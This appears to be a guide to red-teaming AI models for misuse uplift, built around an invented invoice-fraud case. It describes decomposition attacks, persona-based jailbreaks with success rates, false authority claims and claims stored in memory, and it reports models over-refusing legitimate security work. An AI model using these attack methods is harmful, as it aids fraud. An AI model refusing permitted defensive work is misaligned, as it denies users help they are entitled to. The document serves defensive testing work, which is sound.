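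Selecting questions that weak models failed is reasonable when the aim is to find uplift, but the result describes the rare questions where help matters most, not the average benefit over everything an attacker might ask. The filter can also let in questions that the weak model happened to miss. A model that answers a question correctly half the time would still fail at least four of five runs about 19 percent of the time. A red team that uses such a filter should run the weak model again on the final set and use the new score as the baseline.

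The answer key was based on agreement among DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 rather than written by an expert, so an error all three shared would be marked correct. This may also have inflated the baseline score of Qwen3-235B, because Qwen3 helped to set the key. Still, the questions do seem to test knowledge of biology, since ten models' scores on the benchmark closely matched their general ability in the subject, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

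The multiple-choice format is a more serious limitation. The attacking software in this test received four options, including the right one, and could use them when it wrote the subquestions. A real attacker has no such list. Recognising a correct answer is also much easier than producing a complete plan, and even a complete plan can fail when someone carries it out. Even if Tarnwick's criminal has a perfect letter and invoice, an accounts clerk may phone the real supplier. In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A correct answer brings him closer to causing harm only if missing knowledge was holding him back.

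### What newer tests add

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the later GPT-5.2, on 600 harmful aims that called for written answers. The same unrestricted open model split every aim into five questions and combined the replies, so the tests differed only in which model answered the questions.

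GPT-5.2 answered 79.0 percent of the questions without any refusal. It refused 1.8 percent completely and 19.2 percent in part, the highest rate of partial refusal among the eight models. Liao and colleagues argue that partial refusals are a weakness because the model still supplies fragments that the attacker can use. A red team that scores each reply as either a refusal or an answer will miss this weakness.

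Four other models then judged which of two combined answers would help the attacker more. Larger members of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families often beat smaller ones, and GPT-5.2 remained competitive. DeepSeek-Chat did comparatively poorly, probably because it refused 11.1 percent of the questions outright. These comparisons rank the models but don't measure uplift as the formula defines it, because they don't include the attacker's own model working alone. Some pairs of judges also agreed poorly, and the researchers say that experts would have to review the answers before anyone drew conclusions about real harm.

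The paper supports the trend with a theorem. Let Rₙ be the probability that the combined answers from model n amount to something forbidden, and let R* be the same probability for an ideal model that had perfectly learned the patterns in its training data. If k is the number of pieces and Δₙ is the model's average shortfall from that ideal on each piece, then:

|Rₙ − R*| ≤ √(kΔₙ / 2)

As a model improves, Δₙ falls and the bound holds the risk closer to R*, which can mean more risk or less, depending on what the training data contain. The bound is also loose: with five pieces, it rules nothing out unless Δₙ is below 0.4. Real models may well exceed that, because Δₙ covers a whole answer rather than a single word. The comparisons between models are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

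Written answers prevent guessing but are harder to grade. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, planted mistakes in answers about hazardous chemistry. An automated grader that looked for technical keywords caught 10.5 percent of them, while one that compared how two answers handled each stage of the task caught 50.9 percent. The second grader also agreed with human experts on 88 percent of comparisons, against 75 percent for the keyword grader and 72 percent for a rule that always chose the longer answer. Many open-ended tests may therefore credit an attacker with convincing answers that would fail in practice.

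That study measured how much harmless answers from a guarded model could improve an open model at dangerous tasks, and also checked whether the open model could improve as much from its own answers or from free textbooks. The open model gained little or nothing from either. Textbooks at school and undergraduate level are only a rough substitute for the whole internet, but this comparison comes closer to showing what an attacker could have found without the guarded model.

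### Trials with people

None of these tests includes a person who can check a result, notice a mistake and ask again. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests are repeatable and cover many kinds of tasks but represent this back-and-forth poorly, whereas trials with people directly measure how much help the model adds.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes how to run such trials for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Participants without expert knowledge write a plan, some with the model and some with only a search engine. The difference between their scores shows whether the model helps create a plan from scratch. One group starts with the search engine and gets the model on the second day, which shows whether the model improves an existing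 plan. This group may improve just because it has had more time, so a team should compare it with participants who continue without the model.

A red team could adapt this design to the Tarnwick fraud. One group would prepare the documents with a search engine and ordinary office software. A second group would also have an unrestricted open model. A third would have all of these plus the tested model, but could give the tested model only innocuous pieces of the work. Fraud investigators would grade the documents without knowing which group had produced them. The difference between the second and third groups' grades would measure the tested model's uplift, and the first group's results would show how much of the work needs no AI. This trial is too slow to repeat for every new version of a model, but the team could run it occasionally to check whether its automated uplift scores predict what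 people can actually do.

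## Testing roles that the model is asked to play

Instead of splitting a task, an attacker can give the model a role to play. He might tell Tarnwick's office agent that it is a swindler in a crime novel, or an accounts assistant who never questions an instruction, and then ask for the false notice of changed bank details. If the request stays the same, a change in the agent's answer must come from the role or from the extra text that sets it up, and a good test separates these two causes.

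### Why a role might change the answer

Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims conflict when a model is told to stay in character, because refusing breaks the role. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict in harmless fiction. They asked models to play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had another model score how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but well-meaning characters and selfish ones. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages the deceit and manipulation that such characters need. But villains made up only 2.6 percent of the character portrayals in the study's source material, so models may also have seen fewer examples of them.

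Another possible explanation is that the model imitates the character it is asked to play. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, it learns to continue text by and about all kinds of people, so it can predict what a swindler would say next. *The Assistant Axis* treats the helpful assistant as one more character, which later training makes the default. The researchers opened conversations that put the model in one of 275 roles, then asked harmful questions. The further a role had moved the model's activations from the assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The kind of character also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon produced more harmful answers.

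A role can also grow stronger or weaker during a long conversation, depending on what the user talks about. In the same study, simulated users talked to three open models for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The characters faded, especially when the user brought ordinary tasks, and the answers came to resemble those of the same models without a role.

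### Persona modulation in 2023

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., 2023) measured how much assigned personas increased harmful replies from three leading models of the time. The researchers listed 43 categories of content that providers prohibited and had GPT-4 write one request for each. For each request, GPT-4 then invented five personas likely to comply and wrote three prompts to establish each persona. Sampling three replies to each prompt gave 45 replies per category and 1,935 per model. For comparison, the researchers sent each request 20 times without a persona. GPT-4 also judged whether each reply contained the intended kind of harm.

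| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% | 59.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 42.5% | 42.3 points |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.2% | 35.9% | 35.7 points |

One passage in the paper swaps the figures for Vicuna and Claude 2. The paper also emphasises that GPT-4's rate of harmful replies rose 185-fold, but only two of the 860 replies without a persona (0.23 percent) were harmful. With one such reply the increase would have been about 365-fold, and with three about 122-fold. The rise of 42 percentage points is a more stable measure. The true rates with a persona may have been higher, because the judge missed about a third of the harmful replies in a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

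Some of the requests were harmless without the persona, which is a more serious problem for a tester. One was a question about the roles of men and women in society. Nothing in the question called for a refusal or a sexist answer, but playing a bigoted persona did call for a sexist answer. A persona can therefore add harmful content to an answer without overcoming a refusal. Some of the highest rates were for xenophobia (96 percent), disinformation (83 percent) and sexism (81 percent), where much of the harm can lie in the opinions a character expresses.

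Shah and colleagues also obtained instructions for making drugs and bombs, but with a person adjusting the attack and continuing the conversation. They estimate that each of these attacks took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for one written entirely by hand. They give examples of these results but no overall success rate.

### What newer measurements show

Some newer models remained vulnerable to the 2023 prompts. *The Assistant Axis* tried 1,100 combinations of persona and question from that study on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the researchers asked the questions without a persona. A different model judged the replies, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

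Recent Claude models resist familiar role-play much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of them with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. One group of attacks used fixed templates, including an old form of role-play, ciphers and other disguises. These attacks succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Claude Fable 5.

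In another group, an attacking model rewrote each request once, using persuasion techniques such as role-play, hypothetical situations and appeals to authority. The success rate was 3.00 percent on Opus 4.8, 0.42 percent on Fable 5 and 7.63 percent on the newer Fable 5.1. Neither group isolates role-play, and a different attacking model wrote the requests for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a team that tries only published templates could get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to a role written for a specific request.

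Whether a newer model is safer than older ones can depend on the kind of test, so a single safety score can hide important differences. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5, and it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

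Roles can also cause over-refusal. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, at the start of dialogues, models with an assigned character answered more unsafe questions and refused more safe ones than the same models without one. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 open models only legitimate text-classification tasks and personas based on gender, race, religion or disability. The models refused 14.7 percent of the tasks about offensive language but 1.4 percent of those about logic. On the offensive-language tasks, personas raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate by 13 points, while several other models refused nothing with or without a persona. The researchers conclude that people have overestimated the effect of personas, and that the choice of model and task matters more.

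### Personas in a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a persona in a model's activations and try to change it. A persona vector is the average activation when a model shows a trait minus the average when it does not. Developers can monitor a trait with this vector or subtract the vector to suppress the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The assistant axis is similar but compares the default assistant with the average of many other roles.

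*The Assistant Axis* used this direction to stop models from moving too far from the assistant. At selected layers, the software changed the activations as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the direction of the axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the assistant. The formula changes the activations only when this value falls below a floor, τ, and then it adds just enough of v to raise the value to τ.

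The method cut harmful replies to the 2023 persona prompts by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability. But many attacks still worked because the models' starting rates were so high. A 60 percent cut from 65.3 percent, the lowest starting rate in the study, would leave about 26 percent. The researchers also chose the floor and the layers by their results on these tests, so the method may work less well against new personas.

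Other work suggests that a persona can stop a model from acting on a refusal it has already formed. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant character, and the refusal rate on 313 forbidden requests fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. Removing the character's direction at the same layer restored the rate to 96.8 percent, but this does little more than undo the edit. The better evidence is that removing it two layers later restored the rate to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6 percent.

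Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found a compatible pattern using ordinary prompts. When role-play overcame a refusal in small open models, the activations for harmful and harmless requests still differed clearly at the request itself, but much less at the point where the answer begins. The models apparently still represented the harm, but that representation no longer influenced the reply enough to cause a refusal.

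Changing the activations can restore refusals, but some of the edits that Chowdhury and colleagues tried also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that neither strengthening refusal nor suppressing the persona was enough by itself under role-play, though the two worked together. Limiting a persona's effect on activations can therefore reduce harmful compliance, but the evidence comes from open models well behind the frontier. A developer that uses such a method still needs to test how the finished system behaves.

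### Designing the test

A red team should send the same requests with no role, with a neutral role, and with the role under test. For Tarnwick's agent, the neutral role might be a clerk with a name, a desk and a bus journey to work, described at the same length as the swindler. Both personas in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona, but without a neutral role, such as a bare name, the researchers couldn't tell whether the particular characters mattered or any role would have had the same effect.

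Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject and in the same format. The team should also include harmless fiction, such as a scene in which a swindler boasts about his success without explaining his method. A model that refuses to write this scene may be reacting to the character rather than to danger.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Neutral role and no role | Any role, or just the extra text, changes the answer |
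| Role under test and neutral role | The particular character has an effect |
| Harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, in the same role | The model can still tell them apart |
| Harmless fiction with the role and with a neutral character | The model objects to the character itself |
| Long and short conversations | The role's effect grows or fades over time |

The method in *Persistent Personas?* saves a lot of work in testing long conversations, because testers don't have to hold a new conversation for every question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues recorded a long dialogue for each model and role, then cut it to ten lengths, from an empty history to the full dialogue. They asked every test question after each version to measure the effect of length. Some dialogues were about the character, and others were about ordinary tasks. A red team should do the same, and add a version in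 which the attacker repeats the role just before the harmful request, since a real attacker can easily do this if the model starts to slip out of character.

Everything else should stay the same across the conditions, including the tools, the system message and any claim the user makes about his authority. Chowdhury and colleagues note that when they added role-play for the Llama and Qwen models, they also removed a standard system message, so the comparison can't measure the effect of role-play alone. They kept the system message constant in a later experiment.

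These studies scored written replies. If the system under test is an agent, the team also has to check what the agent did, because it may write like a swindler without actually sending anything.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a team sends 200 harmful requests to an agent, each once without a role and once with the swindler role. The attack succeeds on 6 requests without the role and 30 with it. It succeeds both times on 4 requests.

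| | Succeeds with the role | Fails with the role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the role | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Fails without the role | 26 | 168 | 194 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The success rate rises from 3 to 15 percent. To decide whether chance could explain the increase, the team should look only at the 28 requests whose result changed, because the 4 that succeeded both times and the 168 that failed both times don't show which condition is more dangerous.

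If the role made no difference, a changed result would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. Here 26 requests succeeded only with the role and 2 only without it. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, compares the two numbers:

(26 − 2)² / (26 + 2) = 576 / 28 ≈ 20.6

By convention, a value above 3.84 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a larger value only about 5 percent of the time. A value of 20.6 is far above that threshold. The exact probability that 28 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 2, in either direction, is about 3 in a million.

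The totals of 6 and 30 would not be enough to calculate this statistic. If no request had succeeded both times, 30 would have succeeded only with the role and 6 only without it, and the statistic would be 16. If all 6 had also succeeded with the role, 24 would have succeeded only with the role and none only without it, and the statistic would be 24. A report should therefore publish the full table.

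The test shows that the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the team also needs to report its size. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-point increase runs from 7 to 17 points. The calculation assumes 200 separate requests. Ten rewordings of each of 20 requests would give much less evidence, because the rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together.

The result doesn't yet show that the swindler's character caused the increase. Suppose the neutral clerk role succeeds on 24 requests, 20 of which also succeed with the swindler. Then 10 requests succeed only with the swindler and 4 only with the clerk. McNemar's statistic is (10 − 4)² / 14, or about 2.6, which is below the usual threshold for significance. Most of the increase would then have appeared with any role of that length, and there would be only weak evidence that the swindler added to it.

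### Common errors

A reply can sound menacing without helping anyone do harm, yet some teams count an unpleasant tone as harm. Yi and colleagues found that models playing villains often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression. Refusal counts can mislead in the same way. In one dialogue from *Persistent Personas?*, a user asked a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the manager in the comedy *The Office*, how to snipe a local politician. The model didn't refuse, but it talked about exposing the politician's failings rather than shooting him. For the Tarnwick fraud, a judge should ignore how the character talks about the letter and assess whether it would deceive an accounts clerk.

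A reply can also fail to help because it makes no sense. When Zhong and Li pushed Llama towards the compliant character, it stopped refusing almost entirely, but they classed 56.2 percent of its replies as degenerate, meaning incoherent or partly leaking output, and only 42.2 percent as real compliance. Searching for stock phrases of refusal can instead undercount compliance, because under role-play a model may open with a disclaimer and then comply. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes this pattern. Even capable judges disagree about such cases. Franco's five judge models reviewed the same 6,840 apparent successes, and the strictest confirmed 20.0 percent of them and the most lenient 66.5 percent. A team should have people check a sample from every condition, since a judge misled by tone will make more errors when the model is in character.

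Another error is to credit the persona with the effect of the whole prompt. Role-play prompts usually name a character, describe a situation and tell the model how to respond. Chowdhury and colleagues tested these three parts in every combination on four open models. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points on average, much less than adding the situation to the response instructions or the instructions to the situation. A team that only compared the full prompt with a bare request would have attributed all of these effects to the role. Comparing the persona with a neutral role of equal length guards against part of this error, but the team also has to keep the situation and the response instructions the same.

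The last error is to try many personas and report only the most successful. If a team runs independent tests of 20 personas that have no effect, each at the 5 percent significance threshold, the chance that at least one will appear to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Shah and colleagues avoided this error by averaging over every persona and prompt they generated. Software that generates personas, such as PersonaTeaming, makes the error easier to commit because it can produce so many.

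The best persona still matters, because an attacker will look for it. The team can choose it using one set of requests and then measure it on a separate set. If the team counts a request as successful when it works with any of 15 personas, it must also try the request 15 times without a persona. A request that succeeds 2 percent of the time, independently on each try, has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, even if the personas have no effect.

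## Testing what users claim about themselves

Suppose two people ask Tarnwick's office agent for the same letter about a supplier's new bank details, and both say that the company has hired them to test its staff. One is telling the truth and the other is a thief. If the agent follows a rule based only on what they say, it has to treat them alike.

Real users make claims about themselves when they ask security questions. For *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) took 150 requests from a public security forum. In one, a user who said he was testing his own website asked about getting around its limit on login attempts. The researchers' experts judged that a model should refuse, although the user may well have been honest.

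Claiming authority can make a model less willing to help an honest user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to three models during a cyber-defence competition. The models refused 21.8 percent of the requests that mentioned the competition or the student's authority, but only 11.6 percent of the others. Removing the claims lowered refusals on the same tasks to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

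The evidence for this effect is weak. The published percentages imply that only about 130 requests contained a claim, so the fall amounts to roughly ten replies. The researchers also seem to have reworded only the requests that the models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The models date from 2024. In the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos studied, by contrast, simply claiming to have permission often seemed to work. A team therefore can't assume a claim will make its own model more or less likely to comply.

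### Crossing the claim with the true purpose

A red team can test how users' claims about themselves affect the system by giving it the same tasks under three conditions: no claim, an unverified claim and a verified claim. The team can run each condition with both an honest user and an impostor.

| Claim | Honest tester | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusals show how much honest work the system blocks by default | Help shows how much harm it allows by default |
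| Unverified | A fall in refusals means that the claim helps honest users | A rise in help means that lying works |
| Verified | Remaining refusals show what verification fails to unlock | Help shows what a dishonest customer or a stolen account could achieve |

The team needs to measure both the share of the impostor's tasks that achieve the harmful goal and the share of the honest tester's tasks that the system refuses. A model can get a perfect score on either measure alone by refusing everyone or by helping everyone.

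A claim counts as "verified" here only if an account-level check has confirmed it, so a message stating that the user is verified is not enough. Llama, which also questioned the supposed developer in Abbas and Xu's experiment, accepted his claim and then produced an unsupported statement that it had access to internal information about its own deployment. Testers should therefore check the account's permissions directly rather than ask the model about them.

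If the honest tester and the impostor send identical text and nothing else differs, any difference between their results is random. Such a comparison can measure a policy's downsides, but it can't show whether the system can tell the two apart. To test that, the team has to plant evidence the system could find. In the honest version of the Tarnwick task, the company's files might contain a signed agreement for the test. In the other version, there is no agreement, and the account number in the letter belongs to the impostor. An impostor with a verified account could be a thief who stole it or a real security tester whom Tarnwick never hired.

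A verified label might also make a model less careful. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied how agents respond to the displayed identities of other agents. Proving that the identities were genuine raised the harm in every software framework tested, while hiding them usually reduced it. The study did not cover human users, but the result is a good reason to test some plainly harmful requests from verified accounts.

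The right answer also depends on how dangerous the task is. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks built around known software flaws. Each task has three stages: explaining a flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into a working attack. Three security experts rated how close each demonstration would bring an attacker to real misuse. Explanations and low-rated demonstrations counted as safe, and everything else as unsafe. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything.

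In about 18 percent of the comparisons between two experts' ratings, the experts put the demonstration on opposite sides of the line between safe and unsafe. A team that scores refusals as right or wrong should therefore settle its ratings before the test and report how the results change if it moves that line.

### Claims stored from earlier sessions

The crossed test also needs a version in which the claim comes from an earlier session, since one fraud operator in the Talos logs had saved his claim in the assistant's memory. The team can store the same claim in memory or in a configuration file that the agent loads at the start. For comparison, the team should run the tasks with empty memory, with an irrelevant note of similar length, and with a permission that an administrator has set and the user cannot edit.

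The results should show whether the agent still treats the stored claim as something a user said or now treats it as an established fact. The team should also check whether the agent applies a claim about Tarnwick to another company, and whether it still relies on a permission that the administrator has withdrawn. If an application saves the verdict of a quiz like Llama's, its model may treat that verdict as an official record in later sessions.

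A saved history can affect a model's answer even if it contains no claim about the user. Yang and colleagues put invented exchanges before 50 ambiguous security requests and sent them to eight models. The models complied with 75.3 percent of the requests with no history, 81.0 percent when the history showed the assistant agreeing to the same request, and 57.8 percent when it showed the assistant refusing. In a smaller test of 20 requests, the models complied 67.5 percent of the time after the assistant had agreed to an unrelated task and 41.9 percent of the time after a refusal.

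These histories were part of a single conversation, so stored memory may have a different effect. But a team that tests stored claims should also store some past refusals and agreements, to separate the claim's effect from the precedent's. An earlier refusal could cause trouble for honest users with ambiguous requests, though the models still complied with plainly harmless ones 397 times out of 400.

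Companies also have honest reasons to store such statements. A firm might configure its security agent with a note saying it is authorised to analyse attacks. Campbell and colleagues warn that the note could make the agent refuse more often, but they did not test agents.

### What a check changes

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 users claim to be authorised testers and 20 of them are lying. A developer could accept every claim, refuse every claim, or use a check that passes 95 percent of honest users and 10 percent of liars.

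| Policy | Honest users helped | Honest users turned away | Liars helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse every claim | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| Check every claim | 931 | 49 | 2 |

Which policy is best depends on how much harm a liar can do. Let c be the harm from helping one liar, measured in units of the harm from turning away one honest user. Accepting everyone costs 20c, refusing everyone costs 980, and the check costs 49 + 2c. The check is therefore better than accepting everyone if

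49 + 2c < 20c, or c > 2.7

and better than refusing everyone if

49 + 2c < 980, or c < 465.5

For routine work such as reviewing code, c may be so low that checking isn't worth the trouble. For a capability that could shut down a power grid, c could be far above 465, so even two liars would be too many. The developer would then have to use a stricter check or withhold the capability. This favors several levels of access with different checks over a single list of trusted users.

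The example also shows that a failed check reveals little about an applicant. The check rejects 67 people, of whom 49 are honest, so a developer that banned everyone who failed would mostly ban honest users.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

During 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic made access to their models' strongest hacking abilities depend on checks of this kind. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red as the tier for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research. Newer models can require the higher tier. According to OpenAI, by late November both tiers reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red did on GPT-6.2 Astra, and organisations needed further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

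Approval for a tier doesn't necessarily change what the model itself will do. In OpenAI's own test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refused almost all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only through Red, completed 95.0 percent. A team running the crossed test should therefore record whether a filter or the model stopped each request, as Yang and colleagues did. Otherwise it may attribute the model's refusals to the access check.

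The 95 percent figure also shows that safety depends heavily on the access check when a model refuses so little. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the user asks for a tool that gets past a computer's password protection to read saved browser data. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied even though the user gave no reason for wanting the tool.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Security professionals can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, Red Team Access covers authorised attack testing, and Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications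 for Specialized Access with the US government.

| What the developer checks | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Identity, age of at least 18, a paid plan and a physical security key | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a paid plan |
| Organisations | May ask about the organisation, its security work and its intended use | Legal name, address, registration number and a description of its security work |
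| Attack testing | Separate approval with stronger verification; closed to individual applicants | Evidence such as accreditations, certifications or redacted test reports; closed to individuals |

These checks mainly establish who the applicant is and what work he does, not whether a system's owner has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks companies' own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI requires users to stay within systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In both cases the user is making a promise about future work, so a dishonest employee of an approved firm could still name Tarnwick as a client. The developer therefore needs to monitor what customers do after approval.

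Whether failed applicants can reapply also affects security. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, while in August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. In the example, a liar has a 10 percent chance of passing. With three independent attempts, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, and about five of the 20 liars would get in instead of two. A reviewer who remembers the earlier applications should be harder to fool, but a red team should test this. Retries also help honest users, since almost all of the 49 rejected by mistake would pass on a second or third attempt.

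In August OpenAI said it had corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and told users who had received an email about the fault how to reapply, but didn't say how many accounts had lost access or whether any belonged to people who should never have had it. A test of the programme should include withdrawing a user's approval, to see whether open sessions and saved permissions stop working too.

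### The "safety penalty"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. With its help, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

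Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for what defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block security work. An analyst whose request is refused has to do the job by hand, while an attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Talos recommends that companies measure how often models refuse their security staff and keep an alternative model under their own control. Talos also says changing models delayed Hugging Face's response. In its own account, Hugging Face mentions no delay and says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

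Others drew stronger conclusions. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that a company under attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or flag its account. His business depends on open models, but the refusals he describes did happen. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

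Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates, so the complaint doesn't rest on this one incident. In the student competition, the models refused 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8 percent of requests to make systems more secure. Those rates are probably somewhat too high, because in a sample of 200 replies the automated count labelled 50 percent as refusals, while human reviewers found 35 percent. In June Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but an average over all users can hide a much higher rate among security staff.

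The main argument for refusing unverified claims is that attackers can easily lie. If a model unlocks a capability for users who say they were commissioned to run a test, any thief can say the same. Talos has documented both this problem and the safety penalty. In an interview for IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos researcher Nick Biasini found it hard to see how a model could support legitimate red teams while keeping criminals from doing the same things.

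Sacks's argument is strongest where a hosted model gives an attacker little more than an open one would. Talos says that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but gives no measurements. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, open-weight models had the highest success rates, at 62 to 68 percent on safe requests and 59 to 64 percent on unsafe ones. But a closed model that refuses a task cannot succeed at it, so these scores don't show what the closed models could do if they complied. Where a closed model is much more capable, it could help an attacker substantially by accepting false claims.

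Some defensive work could go ahead without users claiming anything about themselves. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refuse a request but comply when only its preamble changes. It proposes judging a request by how much it would contribute to attack and to defence. This might have let Hugging Face analyse its logs without proving anything about itself, since explaining an attack that has already happened usually helps the defender more than the attacker. The framework can't distinguish between the two people who want the Tarnwick letter, because their requests have the same content.

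Verification could help legitimate users, but not quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days, which may be too late for a company that applies after a break-in has started. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one, because being able to request exceptions does not replace a working fallback. A red team can test for this emergency by giving a legitimate user without approval an attack to investigate and measuring how long the user takes to get useful help.

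Verification also requires users to give up some privacy. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so it could keep the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Anthropic normally requires customers in its programme to let it retain their data to check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Individuals must also submit identity documents. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that an independent body could accredit security experts and manage access. Developers might then need to hold fewer documents, but applicants would have to trust another organisation with them.

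Eligibility criteria may reduce risk, but they can also exclude honest people. A freelance tester can't apply for either company's attack-testing tier. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a small firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

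An over-refusal rate that counts only applicants misses everyone who cannot or will not apply. If 200 of the 980 honest users in the example do not apply, the check approves 741 of them rather than 931, but its error rate among honest applicants is still 5 percent.

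## Testing monitors that look across requests

A verified customer can still commit fraud, so providers also monitor how people use a model once they have access. A red team testing these monitors needs to measure whether they detect split tasks, how early they do so, and how many honest users they flag.

### What a monitor can see

How much of the Tarnwick fraud a monitor could detect depends on what it reads.

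| What the monitor reads | What that includes in the Tarnwick fraud | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The letter about new bank details | A request that is harmful by itself | A plan whose pieces all look innocuous |
| One conversation | Every request and reply in that session | A plan that develops over several turns | A plan spread over separate sessions |
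| An account's history | The whole week of conversations | The combination of supplier research, letter and matching invoice | Pieces sent through other accounts or providers |
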